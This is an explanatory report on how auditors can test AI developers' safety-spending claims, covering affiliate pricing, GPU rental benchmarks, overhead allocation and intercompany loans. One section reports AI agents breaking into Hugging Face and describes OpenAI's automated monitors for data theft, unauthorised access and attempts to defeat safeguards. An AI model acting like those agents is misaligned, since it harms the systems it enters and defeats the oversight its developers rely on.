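- It does a substantial part of the same kind of business with unrelated customers, in an open and competitive market.
- Providers commonly buy the item from outside, and it is not a basic element of patient care that they ordinarily supply themselves.
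- The charge is in line with the market and no higher than what the supplier charges others in comparable circumstances.

C would fail the last condition at $4.00, but it could pass all four if it cut its price to $2.50 and rented many of its chips to outsiders. An affiliate that does safety research would have more trouble with the third condition, because research is the core of what a safety budget pays for.

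| Rule | Price allowed for an affiliate's supplies | Abuse it blocks | Main exceptions | Allowed for C's $4.00 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | Up to the market price | Overpaying affiliates; selling to them too cheaply | Shared service companies and some administrative services, at cost; some fuel | $2.50 |
| Government contracts | The affiliate's cost | Adding affiliates' profits to the government's bill | The normal price, if the affiliate usually charges it and the item qualifies | $2.00 |
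| Medicare | Cost or the market price, whichever is lower | Claiming an affiliate's profit or its excessive costs | The full charge, if the provider proves the four points | $2.00 |

These rules also define affiliates differently. The contracting rule requires common control, while FERC's generally requires at least 10% of the votes. FERC can also decide, after a hearing, to treat someone as an affiliate because the two sides are unlikely to bargain at arm's length. A provision like that could cover F, the company owned by the sister of D's owner.

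### What happened when nursing homes switched to related suppliers

The best evidence on how much affiliates inflate prices comes from American nursing homes. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programmes, pay for most of their care, and homes that report low profits have a stronger case for higher payments and looser staffing rules. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, studied homes in Illinois, where the state has collected detailed figures on related-party payments for more than two decades. In 99% of cases, the home and its supplier had exactly the same owners.

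Gandhi and Olenski followed individual homes from four years before they switched to a related supplier until four years after. They compared the change in each home's costs with the change over the same years at homes that had not switched. Simply comparing homes that used related suppliers with homes that did not would have been misleading, because the homes using related suppliers were larger and more often in Chicago, where property and managers may cost more. They found 83 homes that had owned their buildings and began renting from a related company, and 79 that began paying a related management company.

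When nursing homes sold their buildings to their owners' property companies and rented them back, their property costs rose by $1,744 a bed, or 42.4%. These costs should have stayed about the same, because the homes still occupied the same buildings. The homes saved roughly $2,600 a bed in interest, depreciation and property tax, but paid their new landlords roughly $4,300 a bed. Management costs rose by $1,124 a bed, or 24.6%, after homes switched to a related management company. Costs had not been rising unusually fast before either kind of switch, and Gandhi and Olenski found little evidence that patients' care changed afterwards.

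To estimate the profit in each payment, Gandhi and Olenski divided it into the part that covered real costs and the part that did not. If θ is the share of a payment *p* that covers real costs, then

hidden profit = (1 − θ) × *p*

For C's bill, θ is 0.5, so half of the payment is profit. For the nursing homes, Gandhi and Olenski estimated that 36.1% of related-party property payments and 41.7% of management payments were profit. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 16% to 56% for property and 12% to 72% for management.

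Applying these margins to every home that paid related suppliers raised average profit in 2019 from the reported $137,632 to $428,398. This means about 68% of the industry's profits in the state were hidden, according to the September 2025 revision of the paper. Gandhi and Olenski put the share at 63% in an earlier version.

The study has two main weaknesses. It assumes that homes did not start getting more or better services when they switched to related suppliers, which nobody can test directly. This is easy to believe for buildings but less so for management. Its total also assumes that the homes that switched were typical, but 62% of homes already used related suppliers when the data began, and their mark-ups may be higher or lower. Gandhi and Olenski think the practices they found are probably legal.

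The mark-up on therapy was only 2.2%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that owners may avoid inflating therapy bills because auditors can compare them with insurance claims and patients' assessments. Management has no obvious unit, so an auditor cannot easily tell whether a home has paid for too much of it. In D's budget, C's machine hours are more like therapy, and S's research is more like management. But counting the hours protects D's budget only if somebody also checks the hourly price.

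Rules alone did not stop the nursing homes from overpaying related companies. Illinois tried to account for related parties' costs when it set its payments, and the Medicare cost report has a worksheet for reducing related companies' charges to cost, according to its CMS instructions. Gandhi and Olenski write that authorities rarely enforce the reporting requirements and that owners can easily get around them, for example by having the related company pay the owners or their relatives and record the payments as costs. Consumer Voice (2024), an advocacy group for residents, found that some homes paid related companies nearly 1,200% more than the companies' reported costs, with little or no federal scrutiny of how the money was used.

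An auditor could use the same before-and-after comparison if D had run its own data centres before transferring them to C. D's cost per hour should not jump when the same chips in the same building get a new legal owner. But computing prices change much faster than property costs, so the auditor would need to compare D with developers that made no such transfer. Few developers are large enough for this comparison, and they do not publish the necessary figures.

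### Finding a market price for computing

The rental price of a single chip can change severalfold within two years. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* reported that Nvidia's H100 chip rented for as much as $8 an hour in early 2024, less than $2 in late 2025 and about $2.77 by October 2026. D's $4.00 would have been half the top price in early 2024 but more than twice the market price in late 2025. An auditor therefore has to compare the price with the market on the day D and C signed the contract. The auditor should also check for later changes, because C could use a rising market as an excuse to renegotiate a contract that an unrelated customer would have held it to. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reported that in August 2026, customers who had signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the market price.

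Market prices vary even on a single day. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 rented on demand from October 2026, up from $3.85. If D's chips were H100s, its $4.00 would be 11% below Nebius's price but 44% above the $2.77 that Al Bayan took from the data company Silicon Data. D's managers would presumably cite Nebius. But on-demand customers pay extra for the freedom to stop at any time, while D keeps the equivalent of 34,000 chips running all year.

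The published indexes also show different trends. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes data from Ornn, another price tracker, in which the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose 120% between January and October 2026. Silicon Data's prices rose only about 20%, from just under $5 to $5.86. The two companies may be tracking different kinds of rental. An auditor who updated an old price with the wrong index could nearly double the amount D may claim.

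Contract length and payment terms also affect the price. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that cloud companies now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. Paying in advance effectively lends the supplier money. If D pays 30% a year early and could have earned 10% interest on it, the advance is worth 3% of the contract price, so C should charge less than a supplier that waits for payment. Longer contracts can also be cheaper. In SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, a Chinese supplier's five-year quote was 3.4% lower than a separate one-year quote, although the quotes came from different regions.

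Until recently, outsiders had little chance of seeing the prices of large private contracts. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, said in a CME Group announcement (2026) that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same computing capacity without knowing who had the better deal. CME, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's indexes on October 5, 2026. Campbell reported in September, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that regulators would not approve them in time.

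In December, a European exchange launched futures based on another set of prices, which Compute Desk calculates. Compute Desk (2026) publishes a daily index for each of four Nvidia chips and says it uses verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. An index like this matches D's purchase more closely than an on-demand price does. The auditor would still want to know whether it includes deals between affiliates, because D's own contract with C could then push up the benchmark.

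Deals between a developer and its investors can distort the comparison too. Lee (2026) argues in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that when a cloud company invests in a developer by giving it computing credits, the developer's use of them does not reflect arm's-length dealing. Much of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI reportedly took this form. A developer given credits this way has less reason to bargain over the hourly rate than one that pays cash. If it uses credits at a list price of $4.00 an hour when cash customers pay $2.50, it should charge its safety budget $2.50, and an auditor should not use the $4.00 rate as a benchmark for anyone else.

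Internal prices can also be too low to serve as benchmarks. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported that a Chinese university charged its users about 38% less for a chip than a commercial platform did. It warned against comparing the two prices directly because universities have different costs and subsidies.

### The SpaceX leases as benchmarks

SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google are unusually useful benchmarks because they are large, recent and partly public. Neither customer controls SpaceX or is controlled by it. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Verdict reported that the deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with other processors and memory. At about 730 hours a month, Google would pay roughly $11.50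 per chip-hour.

Anthropic's original lease, at $1.25 billion a month, was cheaper per chip. It covered capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic took all of Colossus, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Dividing the fee by those chips gives about $7.80 per chip per hour, but the actual price must be lower because the fee also covered machines in Colossus II. Under later agreements, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Nobody outside the companies can convert that fee into an hourly price per chip without the number and type of chips.

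Both figures are poor evidence that C's $4.00 is cheap, although it is lower than either. Newer chips do more work in an hour, and the fees include other equipment. Google and Anthropic can each leave at 90 days' notice after an initial period, and a customer would normally pay more for that freedom than for a long commitment. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic was also short of computing power when it negotiated. Google is not entirely independent of SpaceX either, since robonomics, in *SpaceX*, cites a report that Google owns about 6% of the company.

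The fees may have changed as well. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* put Google's payment at $800 million a month in November. Google's contract allows it to accept fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX misses a deadline, so an auditor would need to know how many chips SpaceX delivered.

The other terms may be more useful to D's auditor than the price. Google obtained the right to leave, or to pay less, if SpaceX delivered late. An unrelated customer of D's size would probably want similar protection. If D's contract with C has a high price and no remedy for late delivery, the auditor should ask what D received in return.

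### Testing the affiliate's costs

The auditor may not find a good comparison, for example if C rents out chips that its owner designed and nobody else sells. A shortage can also push the market price far above what it costs to supply an hour of chip time. A cost test avoids both problems because C must have paid somebody for its chips, buildings, electricity and staff. The auditor also does not need to decide which of several market prices D would have obtained.

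The auditor can start a market comparison with an invoice and a price list, but a cost test requires documents from C that aren't in D's books: purchase contracts, the equipment register, electricity bills, payroll and records of how many hours each chip was available and in use. If C serves other customers, it must also show how it divided its costs among them.

The estimate of the chips' useful life can affect the result more than any other. Suppose C paid $52,560 for each chip and its share of the server and network, and expects this equipment to last six years. Spread over every hour of those years, it costs $1.00 an hour. Electricity, buildings, staff and other costs add another $1.00, for the total of $2.00. If C assumed a life of three years, the equipment would cost $2.00 an hour and the total would be $3.00. D could then claim $900 million for the same chips and work.

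Companies disagree about how long a GPU's useful life is. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) describes a dispute between those who favour a longer life and those who think about three years is correct. World Journal reported that the investor Michael Burry has accused large cloud companies of understating their costs by assuming that chips last too long. In a safety audit, C would instead have an incentive to assume too short a life, because that would increase the cost D can claim. The auditor can check whether C uses the same life in its published accounts, tax returns and loan applications. Capping claims at the market price also limits how much D can overclaim. Under Medicare's rule, D could claim only $2.50 an hour even if C's books showed a cost of $3.00.

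The price may also include the cost of idle chips. If C owned twice as many chips as D needed and charged D for all of them, the equipment cost would double to $2.00 an hour. D should pay for idle chips that C held in reserve for it, but not for chips that C bought for other customers it failed to attract.

Costs also depend on how the owner financed C. The chips for D cost about $1.8 billion. If C had borrowed that amount at 5%, it would pay $90 million in interest in the first year, or $0.30 for each of D's hours. If the owner supplied the money, C would record no interest, though the owner could have invested the money elsewhere. A cost rule should therefore specify whether to count interest and whether to allow a return on the owner's money. Otherwise, two identical data centres could have different costs. C's $2.00 includes neither interest nor a return on the owner's money.

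The auditor also has to look beyond C's own records. C might rent its building at twice the market rent from another company that D's owner controls, and record the rent as a cost. The auditor would then need to find out what the building cost that company. Similarly, D might sell chips to C and rent them back. If C pays more for the chips than D did, C's costs rise even though the group has bought nothing new, so the auditor should use the original purchase price.

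One serious objection to the cost test is that C could have rented its chips to somebody else. Musk has privately acknowledged that renting out SpaceX's computing capacity pays better than using it to develop AI, according to a New York Times report described by TechRadar. If outsiders would pay C $2.50 for an hour, the owner gives up $2.50 by using that hour for safety, whatever it cost to supply. This is a good argument for counting the market price when C has customers waiting. It is much weaker when C's chips would otherwise sit idle, or when the $2.50 comes from a small market that could not absorb another 300 million hours.

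### Developer D's price test

D's auditor finds contracts of similar size and length for the same chips, which unrelated companies signed in the same month that D and C signed theirs. The prices in those contracts average $2.50 an hour. C opens its books, and the auditor confirms that C's cost is $2.00 an hour.

| Basis | Price per hour | Amount D can claim | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's invoices | $4.00 | $1.2 billion | None |
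| Market price | $2.50 | $750 million | $450 million |
| Cost plus 10% | $2.20 | $660 million | $540 million |
| Cost | $2.00 | $600 million | $600 million |

The rule that sets D's floor determines which row applies. Under the four-part test, only the $450 million above the market price is misallocation. The next $150 million is C's ordinary profit, which D can claim unless the rule counts affiliates' supplies at cost.

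If D's floor follows Medicare's rule, C cannot use the exception because it charges D more than the market price, so the auditor counts only $600 million of the $1.2 billion. Even if the auditor accepts every other charge, D's safety spending falls from $2.0 billion to $1.4 billion, which is 14% of its research and development total, below the required 20%.

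## Testing how shared costs are divided

Developer D charges its safety budget $300 million for overhead, but no supplier ever sent D a bill for that amount. D puts $1.5 billion of research overhead, such as offices, recruitment, computer support and management, into one pool. It then works out how much safety should pay with a formula:

charge to an activity = pool × (activity's share of the allocation base)

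D uses spending as its base. Apart from overhead, it spends $8.5 billion on research and development, of which $1.7 billion, or 20%, goes to its affiliates C and S for safety work. It therefore charges safety 20% of the pool. But safety work accounts for only 8% of D's research staff hours, so a formula based on staff hours would charge safety $120 million. The rents and salaries in the pool are genuine under either formula, so an auditor who checked every invoice would find nothing wrong.

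A base measured in dollars also magnifies the effect of inflated prices. If C had charged D the market price of $2.50 an hour instead of $4.00, D would have spent $1.25 billion on safety out of $8.05 billion, or about 15.5%, and its overhead charge would have been $233 million. C's pricing adds $450 million to the safety budget directly and another $67 million through the overhead formula.

### Cause and benefit

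Accountants generally try to charge a shared cost to whatever caused it or benefited from it. The US government has turned this principle into detailed rules for its contractors, because a company with both government and private customers could otherwise load its overhead onto contracts that reimburse its costs. These Cost Accounting Standards appear in *Part 9904* of the federal acquisition rules. Since June 2026, contractors have had to follow them in full once they receive $100 million of covered contracts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

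The Cost Accounting Standards Board has been dropping standards that ordinary accounting rules now duplicate. It has kept Standard 418, which governs how contractors divide indirect costs, and is moving parts of a rescinded standard into it (*Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, 2026).

Standard 418 requires each pool to be homogeneous, meaning its main costs relate to the contractor's activities in much the same way. Suppose a developer pools $60 million of electricity and cooling with $40 million of office costs, and its safety team uses 5% of the machine hours and 30% of the staff hours. If the developer divides the whole pool by staff hours, the safety team is charged $30 million. If it divides electricity and cooling by machine hours and office costs by staff hours, the charge is $15 million ($3 million plus $12 million), so the single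 pool fails the homogeneity requirement because it doubles the team's charge.

The standard also ranks the possible bases. For a pool that includes a lot of supervision, the contractor normally uses labour hours or labour costs, but machine hours are suitable if most of the pool pays for facilities. For other pools, the best base is how much of the resource each activity consumed. If that can't be measured, the contractor can use the output of the service, such as the number of reports produced. As a last resort, it can use a substitute that varies with the service received. D's spending would be a poor substitute, because D's managers and recruiters do no extra work for safety when C raises its hourly price.

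Standard 403 covers head offices, including a parent company that owns the contractor. eCFR's *9904.403-40 Fundamental requirement* (2026) requires the head office to charge each cost directly to the company it belongs to wherever practical. The head office divides the cost of central services, such as data processing, by how much each company used, and spreads the remaining costs, typically those of the chief executive and the finance chief, across the whole group.

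If those remaining costs exceed a threshold, each company pays the average of its shares of the group's payroll, revenue and physical assets. A research company with 30% of the payroll, 6% of the revenue and 9% of the assets would pay 15%. The threshold is low for large groups, at about $33 million for one with $13 billion of revenue. Revenue in this formula includes sales to other companies in the group, minus purchases from them. If C raised its price to D, C would therefore pay more of the head office's costs and D less, offsetting a little of the overcharge.

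The federal rules for grants, in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply the same principle to universities and charities. A grant bears a shared cost in proportion to the benefit it receives. If the work is too intertwined to measure the benefit, the recipient can use any reasonable method that it documents. It cannot move a cost to another grant just because the first has run out of money.

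FERC requires service companies that bill utilities at cost to describe their allocation methods in an annual report, so regulators can check the formula as well as the bill. A safety regulator could ask AI developers for the same kind of description.

### The auditor's tests

An auditor can start by recalculating the charge with every base the developer could reasonably have used. If the results are close, the choice of base hardly matters. If they range from $120 million to $300 million, as D's do, the developer has to explain its choice, especially if it picked the base that gives the highest figure.

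The auditor also checks whether the developer used the same method in earlier years and in its other reports. For example, D might divide the same pool by staff hours when it bills a government customer and by spending when it reports on safety. A change of method can be legitimate, but the auditor should ask what change in the business justifies it.

D can also charge safety twice for the same kind of cost by treating that cost inconsistently. Suppose D charges the safety team's lawyers directly to safety and leaves every other team's lawyers in the pool. Safety then pays for all of its own lawyers and 20% of everyone else's. Standard 402 forbids this by requiring a contractor to treat costs with the same purpose, in similar circumstances, either always as direct costs or always as overhead. An auditor can check for double charges by listing the types of cost that D charges directly to safety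 and searching the pool for them.

Staff hours are only as reliable as the timesheets that record them. Under the federal grant rules, payroll charges must reflect the work people did, and an estimate made in advance isn't enough on its own. The auditor can ask a sample of researchers what they worked on last month and compare their answers with their timesheets, calendars and project records. Timesheets that show exactly the same split every week, or that managers completed after the year ended, deserve particular attention.

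Staff hours are a sensible way to divide rent but a poor way to divide the cost of AI agents, because even accurate timesheets do not measure how much computing each person uses. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, valued at the prices customers pay. Some used more than $7,000 a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Two researchers could therefore work the same hours, with one using more than ten times as much computing as the other.

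The auditor must also remove costs that the rule forbids before dividing the pool. If D's pool contained $50 million of advertising, D's formula would allocate $10 million of it to safety, even though nobody had charged advertising to safety directly.

### Stanford University's overhead

The US government pays universities for the direct costs of the research it sponsors, plus a percentage for overhead. Stanford's percentage rose from 58% in 1980 to 74% in 1990, when the average was about 50%. At 74%, a $1 million research project cost the government $1.74 million (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

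Paul Biddle oversaw Stanford's research contracts for the Office of Naval Research, which negotiated the university's overhead rate. In 1990 he alleged that Stanford might have overcharged the government by $200 million during the 1980s, about a third of the overhead it had received. Faculty members had also questioned the rate. A House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate, and GAO examined 219 transactions from 74 accounts.

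Investigators found $3.6 million of unallowable or inappropriate costs in Stanford's cost pools, and Stanford had billed the government for almost $1 million of this (GAO, 1991). *Federally Sponsored Research*, GAO official Milton Socolar's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes the items. The most famous was a 72-foot yacht, the Victoria, which Stanford had bought for $100,000 but recorded at its appraised value of $1.2 million. In the first year, Stanford recorded $120,000 of depreciation, more than it had paid for the boat, and the government's share was about $30,000. Stanford officials had assured the investigators that the government was not paying for the yacht, but discovered their mistake when the investigators asked for the purchase documents.

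Stanford had also left $707,737 of administrative costs for its shopping centre in a pool in 1986 and 1987. It had correctly removed such costs in 1985 and did so again in 1988, so comparing the years would have exposed the error. Other charges included silverware and cedar closet liners for the university president's house. The government was also helping to maintain the house of a former chancellor who had died in 1985. Stanford defended this as an employee benefit.

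The overhead formulas involved much more money than the yacht or the silverware. Stanford had about 90 active memoranda of understanding with the Navy office on how to calculate overhead, and some replaced the government's default methods with the university's own studies. The library study allocated $12.5 million to research in one year, compared with $5.2 million under the default method. It assigned none of the cost of buying and preparing books to users from outside Stanford, although they benefited too.

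To divide utility costs, a consultant selected ten buildings used mainly for research, out of 18 that happened to have meters, and applied the results to all 660 buildings on campus. This assigned $8.8 million of the cost to research instead of $4.7 million. The library and utility studies together added $11.4 million to research costs in a year, although the government did not sponsor all of that research.

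The Navy office's inspector general concluded in early 1991 that Stanford appeared to have overbilled the government. But the inspector general called Biddle's calculations speculative and found no evidence of collusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Says Stanford Overbilled U.S. but Rejects $200-Million Estimate*. Socolar testified that the inspector general also found that the Navy office had agreed to the memoranda without a formal audit or legal review.

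Stanford had asked for a rate of 78% for fiscal year 1991. The Navy office set a provisional rate of 72% in December 1990 and cut it to 70% in February. In April it cancelled the memoranda retroactively to the previous September and reduced the rate to 55.5%. The Stanford University News Service reported that Stanford objected that this was far below its real costs. In May the university repaid $1,030,117 for charges it had withdrawn, according to the News Service's *Confusion resolved; government accepts two Stanford checks*.

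Stanford then filed claims for more than $60 million over the lower rate, while Biddle raised his estimate of the overcharges to $480 million. Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, announced he would resign because of the scandal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Investigated on New Overbilling Charges*.

In October 1994, Stanford agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle all years from 1981 to 1992 and dropped its own claims. The Navy office acknowledged that the memoranda had been valid and binding, according to the Stanford University News Service (1994). It also concluded that it had no claim of "fraud, misrepresentation, or other wrongdoing" by Stanford, as quoted in Stanford University's *Financial Infrastructure*. Biddle's private fraud suit, which the Justice Department had declined to join, was still pending. By then Stanford had spent more than $25 million on outside accountants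 and consultants.

The settlement cleared Stanford of wrongdoing, but it did not establish that the library and utility studies had divided costs fairly. Stanford had followed formulas that the government had accepted, and the government could not easily reclaim money by rejecting them years later. A regulator of safety budgets could reduce this risk by auditing each formula before approving it and giving each approval an expiry date.

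GAO's *Federally Sponsored Research* (1992) identified many deficiencies in allocation methods at three other universities, including some that auditors had reviewed but not questioned. The government also capped what it would pay for universities' administrative costs at 26%, which reduced its payments by about $104 million a year, according to GAO's *University Research*. A similar cap on overhead in safety budgets would reduce disputes, though it would also exclude some genuine costs.

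### Shared costs at an AI developer

As with C's idle chips, an auditor has to find out who needed a developer's spare capacity. The federal grant rules generally allow the cost of spare capacity that an organisation reasonably expected to need. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, of which safety uses 10,000, other work uses 70,000 and 20,000 are idle. If the developer keeps the idle chips for surges in customer demand, safety should pay for none of them. If safety and other work rely on them in proportion to the chips they already use, safety should pay for an eighth, or 2,500. Charging all 20,000 to safety would triple its bill, from 10,000 chips to 30,000.

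Machine hours, the obvious base for dividing the cost of a shared cluster, can misstate each team's share because some chips cost much more than others. Standard 418 lets contractors handle a similar problem in buildings by weighting each square foot to reflect the different costs of offices, factories and warehouses. Suppose safety teams use 40 of every 100 machine hours, all on older chips that cost $1 an hour, while other teams use 60 hours on new chips that cost $3. Dividing the $220 total by hours alone would charge safety 40% of it, although safety's hours cost only $40, or 18%.

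An auditor has to check head-office charges at two steps, because the parent divides its shared costs among companies and the developer then divides its share among activities. Errors at the two steps multiply. Suppose a parent has $1 billion of shared costs, the developer's correct share is 20%, and safety's correct share of that is 8%. The correct charge to safety is $16 million. If the parent instead charges the developer 30%, and the developer assigns 20% of that to safety, the charge to safety is $60 million.

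Training a base model, the general model from which a developer builds its products, is the hardest shared cost to divide. Safety researchers may study the same model that product teams sell. If training cost $1 billion and safety accounts for 5% of the model's later use, a developer that divided the cost by use would charge safety $50 million. If it split the cost equally between its safety and product teams, it would charge safety $500 million. A developer that would have trained the model for its products anyway could also argue that safety caused none of the cost.

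Standard 418 supports charging the safety budget for part of a product's training cost. In one of its illustrations, a manager learns that a colleague is taking a company plane and goes along. The contractor divides the cost of the flight between their two contracts, even though the plane would have flown without the second manager. But training a product isn't extra safety work just because researchers later study it. If a spending floor is meant to increase safety work, the developer should charge safety only for additional training that the researchers requested.

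### OpenAI's monitoring

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded automated monitoring of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot dismiss the warning within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

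OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run its models (inference), counting only the inference that is monitored. In August 2026 it required monitoring for training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools, and for all other use of its Astra model with tools. It did not disclose what share of its computing this represented, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At this rate, a developer that monitored half of its $10 billion of inference would spend $1 billion on monitoring.

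There is a good argument for counting money spent on monitoring as safety spending. OpenAI monitors its models because they might cause harm, and it paused some training for two weeks while it expanded the monitoring and strengthened its research systems. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, The Next Web reported. If a safety floor excluded monitoring, a developer short of chips would have a reason to monitor less and use the chips for research that counted toward the floor.

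The opposing argument is that monitoring is part of the cost of running a dangerous product. Standard 402 gives the example of a contract that involves highly inflammable materials and needs three firemen on duty around the clock. The contractor can charge those firemen directly to that contract if its stated practice distinguishes them from its general fire crew. By the same reasoning, monitoring a training run that makes a model more capable is a cost of that run. The spokesperson described OpenAI's monitoring cost as internal research, but that description would not make it safety research if the monitored work was capability research.

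Monitoring also grows automatically as a developer runs more models. If a developer used all its computing power to run models and monitored everything, 20 of every 120 units would go to monitoring. The developer could then meet a requirement to devote at least one sixth of its computing power to safety without doing any safety research.

The example of the firemen shows which contract should pay for protection. Whether protection should also count toward a safety floor depends on what the floor is for. If the floor reserves money for research, a developer should count the cost of designing and testing better monitors but exclude the cost of running them, much as insurers must exclude fraud prevention from quality improvement. If the floor is also meant to fund protection, the developer should count running costs too, but the rule should set a separate minimum for research so that spending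 on monitoring cannot replace it.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The cost of monitoring customers' use rises with sales, so it is easier to classify as a product cost than the cost of monitoring internal experiments. An auditor should therefore ask for separate monitoring costs for customer services, capability research and safety research. The auditor should also check that the developer has not charged safety twice for the same monitoring, once in the hourly price it charges its safety team and again by assigning the whole monitoring bill to safety.

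### Developer D's overhead test

D's auditor sorts the $1.5 billion pool by type of cost and finds that most of it pays for managers, offices, recruitment and computer support. These costs depend mainly on how many people D employs and how long they work, so staff hours are a better base for dividing them than spending. The auditor checks the timesheets against interviews and confirms that safety accounts for 8% of the hours.

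| Base | Safety's share of the pool | Overhead charge | D's total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 20% | $300 million | $2.0 billion |
| Staff hours | 8% | $120 million | $1.82 billion |

The change removes $180 million and leaves D's safety spending at 18.2% of its research and development total, below the 20% floor, even if the auditor accepts every bill from C and S.

D's spending base is especially unsuitable because the two affiliates' bills make up all of D's direct safety spending and already cover the affiliates' own offices and managers. According to Socolar, the standard base for universities in the Stanford case included only the first $25,000 of each subcontract. That limit keeps a large outside contract from being charged overhead it did not cause.

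D might reply that $500 million of the pool goes to running its research computers and that safety uses 15% of the machine hours. If its records support this, the auditor should allocate that part in proportion to machine hours. Safety's share would be $75 million of it, plus 8% of the other $1 billion, for a total of $155 million. D would still miss its floor by $145 million.

The $180 million was misallocated because it did not serve safety, but it may not have benefited an affiliate. If the pool consists of D's own salaries and rent paid to unrelated landlords, the excess charge only made D's other research look cheaper. If D's owner had billed $500 million of the pool through a holding company, D would have charged safety $100 million of that bill instead of $40 million, and the $60 million difference would have gone to an affiliate.

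## Following money through intercompany balances

Developer D paid its affiliate S $500 million for safety research, and D's bank statements confirm the payment. But S spent only $300 million of it during the year and lent the other $200 million to P, the parent company of both D and S. An auditor who checks only D's invoices and payments will accept the full $500 million, although S has not yet done the last $200 million of work.

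### Why each company's books look right

Companies record every transaction twice, once for what they received and once for what they gave up or now owe. The three companies' entries would look like this:

| Event | Company | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| D pays S | D | Research expense up $500 million, cash down $500 million |
| D pays S | S | Cash up $500 million, work owed to D up $500 million |
| S does part of the research | S | Research costs up $300 million, cash down $300 million |
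| S bills that research against the advance | S | Revenue up $300 million, work owed to D down $300 million |
| S lends the rest to P | S | Loan to P up $200 million, cash down $200 million |
| S lends the rest to P | P | Cash up $200 million, debt to S up $200 million |

S and P have recorded everything correctly. D's entry is wrong, even though a real invoice and a real payment support it. Under US accounting rules, an advance for research is an asset until the supplier does the work, so D should have recorded a $300 million expense and a $200 million prepayment. D's own files may not reveal the mistake. If the spending floor counts payments instead of work, D could correct its accounts and still report $500 million.

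S could also have left the money in its bank account. That would do less harm, because S could still pay for the research, but D would still have reported work that nobody had done.

The money can even return to D if P uses the $200 million to buy new shares in D. D's bank statements would then show a payment to S for research and, later, an investment from P. D could pay the same $200 million to S again the next year. After five rounds, D would have reported $1 billion of safety spending without funding any research.

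S could be lending money to P for an innocent reason. Many groups pool their cash. A bank moves each subsidiary's balance to the parent every evening, and the parent returns it when the subsidiary needs it. DeepMind keeps money in a pool like this within Alphabet. Pooling would explain where the $200 million went, but D would still not have the research.

### Testing the balance

The auditor starts by asking D, S and P what each owed the others on December 31. S's list shows that it owes D $200 million of work, but D's list has no matching asset. The group's accountants should have noticed the same difference, since they cannot cleanly remove a transaction from the consolidated accounts unless both sides' records match. The auditor should ask how they resolved it.

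Many differences have ordinary causes, such as a payment in transit or the use of different exchange rates. Agreement between affiliates is also weak evidence, because the same people may have prepared both lists. The auditor should also ask for gross amounts, because if D owed S $190 million under another contract, the companies might report only the net $10 million.

Next, the auditor sorts the balances by age. An advance paid in December for work in January is ordinary, but one outstanding since February is harder to explain if the contract called for monthly deliveries and none arrived. The group can make an old balance look new by repaying it and immediately advancing the same sum again, so the auditor needs the full payment history as well as the date of the latest invoice.

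Auditors usually arrive after the year has ended, so they can see what happened next. If S completed $200 million of research by March, the advance probably had a real purpose, although the work belongs in the next year's safety budget. If P repaid S with money it had just borrowed from D, P now owes D instead of S, and the group has only moved the debt.

The auditor should get bank records directly from the bank. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial, forged bank statements for almost 20 years and intercepted the confirmation letters that auditors sent. The fraud, which left more than $200 million of customers' money missing, came to light in 2012 when the industry's regulator began confirming balances with banks electronically.

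Even a genuine statement can mislead if it covers only one day. P could repay the $200 million on December 30 and borrow it again on January 3, and S's year-end statement would show the whole sum in the bank. Daily balances for several weeks before and after year-end would reveal this.

Finally, the auditor compares what S has spent with the work it has finished. If S has spent 60% of the advance but finished only two of the ten model tests it promised, the early tests may have been the hardest, or S may have spent some of the money on another customer's project. Payroll records, test results and interviews with researchers can help distinguish these explanations.

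### "Other receivables" in China

Jiang, Lee and Yue (2009) found in *Tunneling through intercorporate loans* that controlling shareholders had used balances like S's loan to siphon billions of renminbi from hundreds of Chinese listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The companies recorded the loans as "other receivables", a heading for money owed to them for reasons other than ordinary sales. Jiang, Lee and Yue used the size of this item to measure tunnelling.

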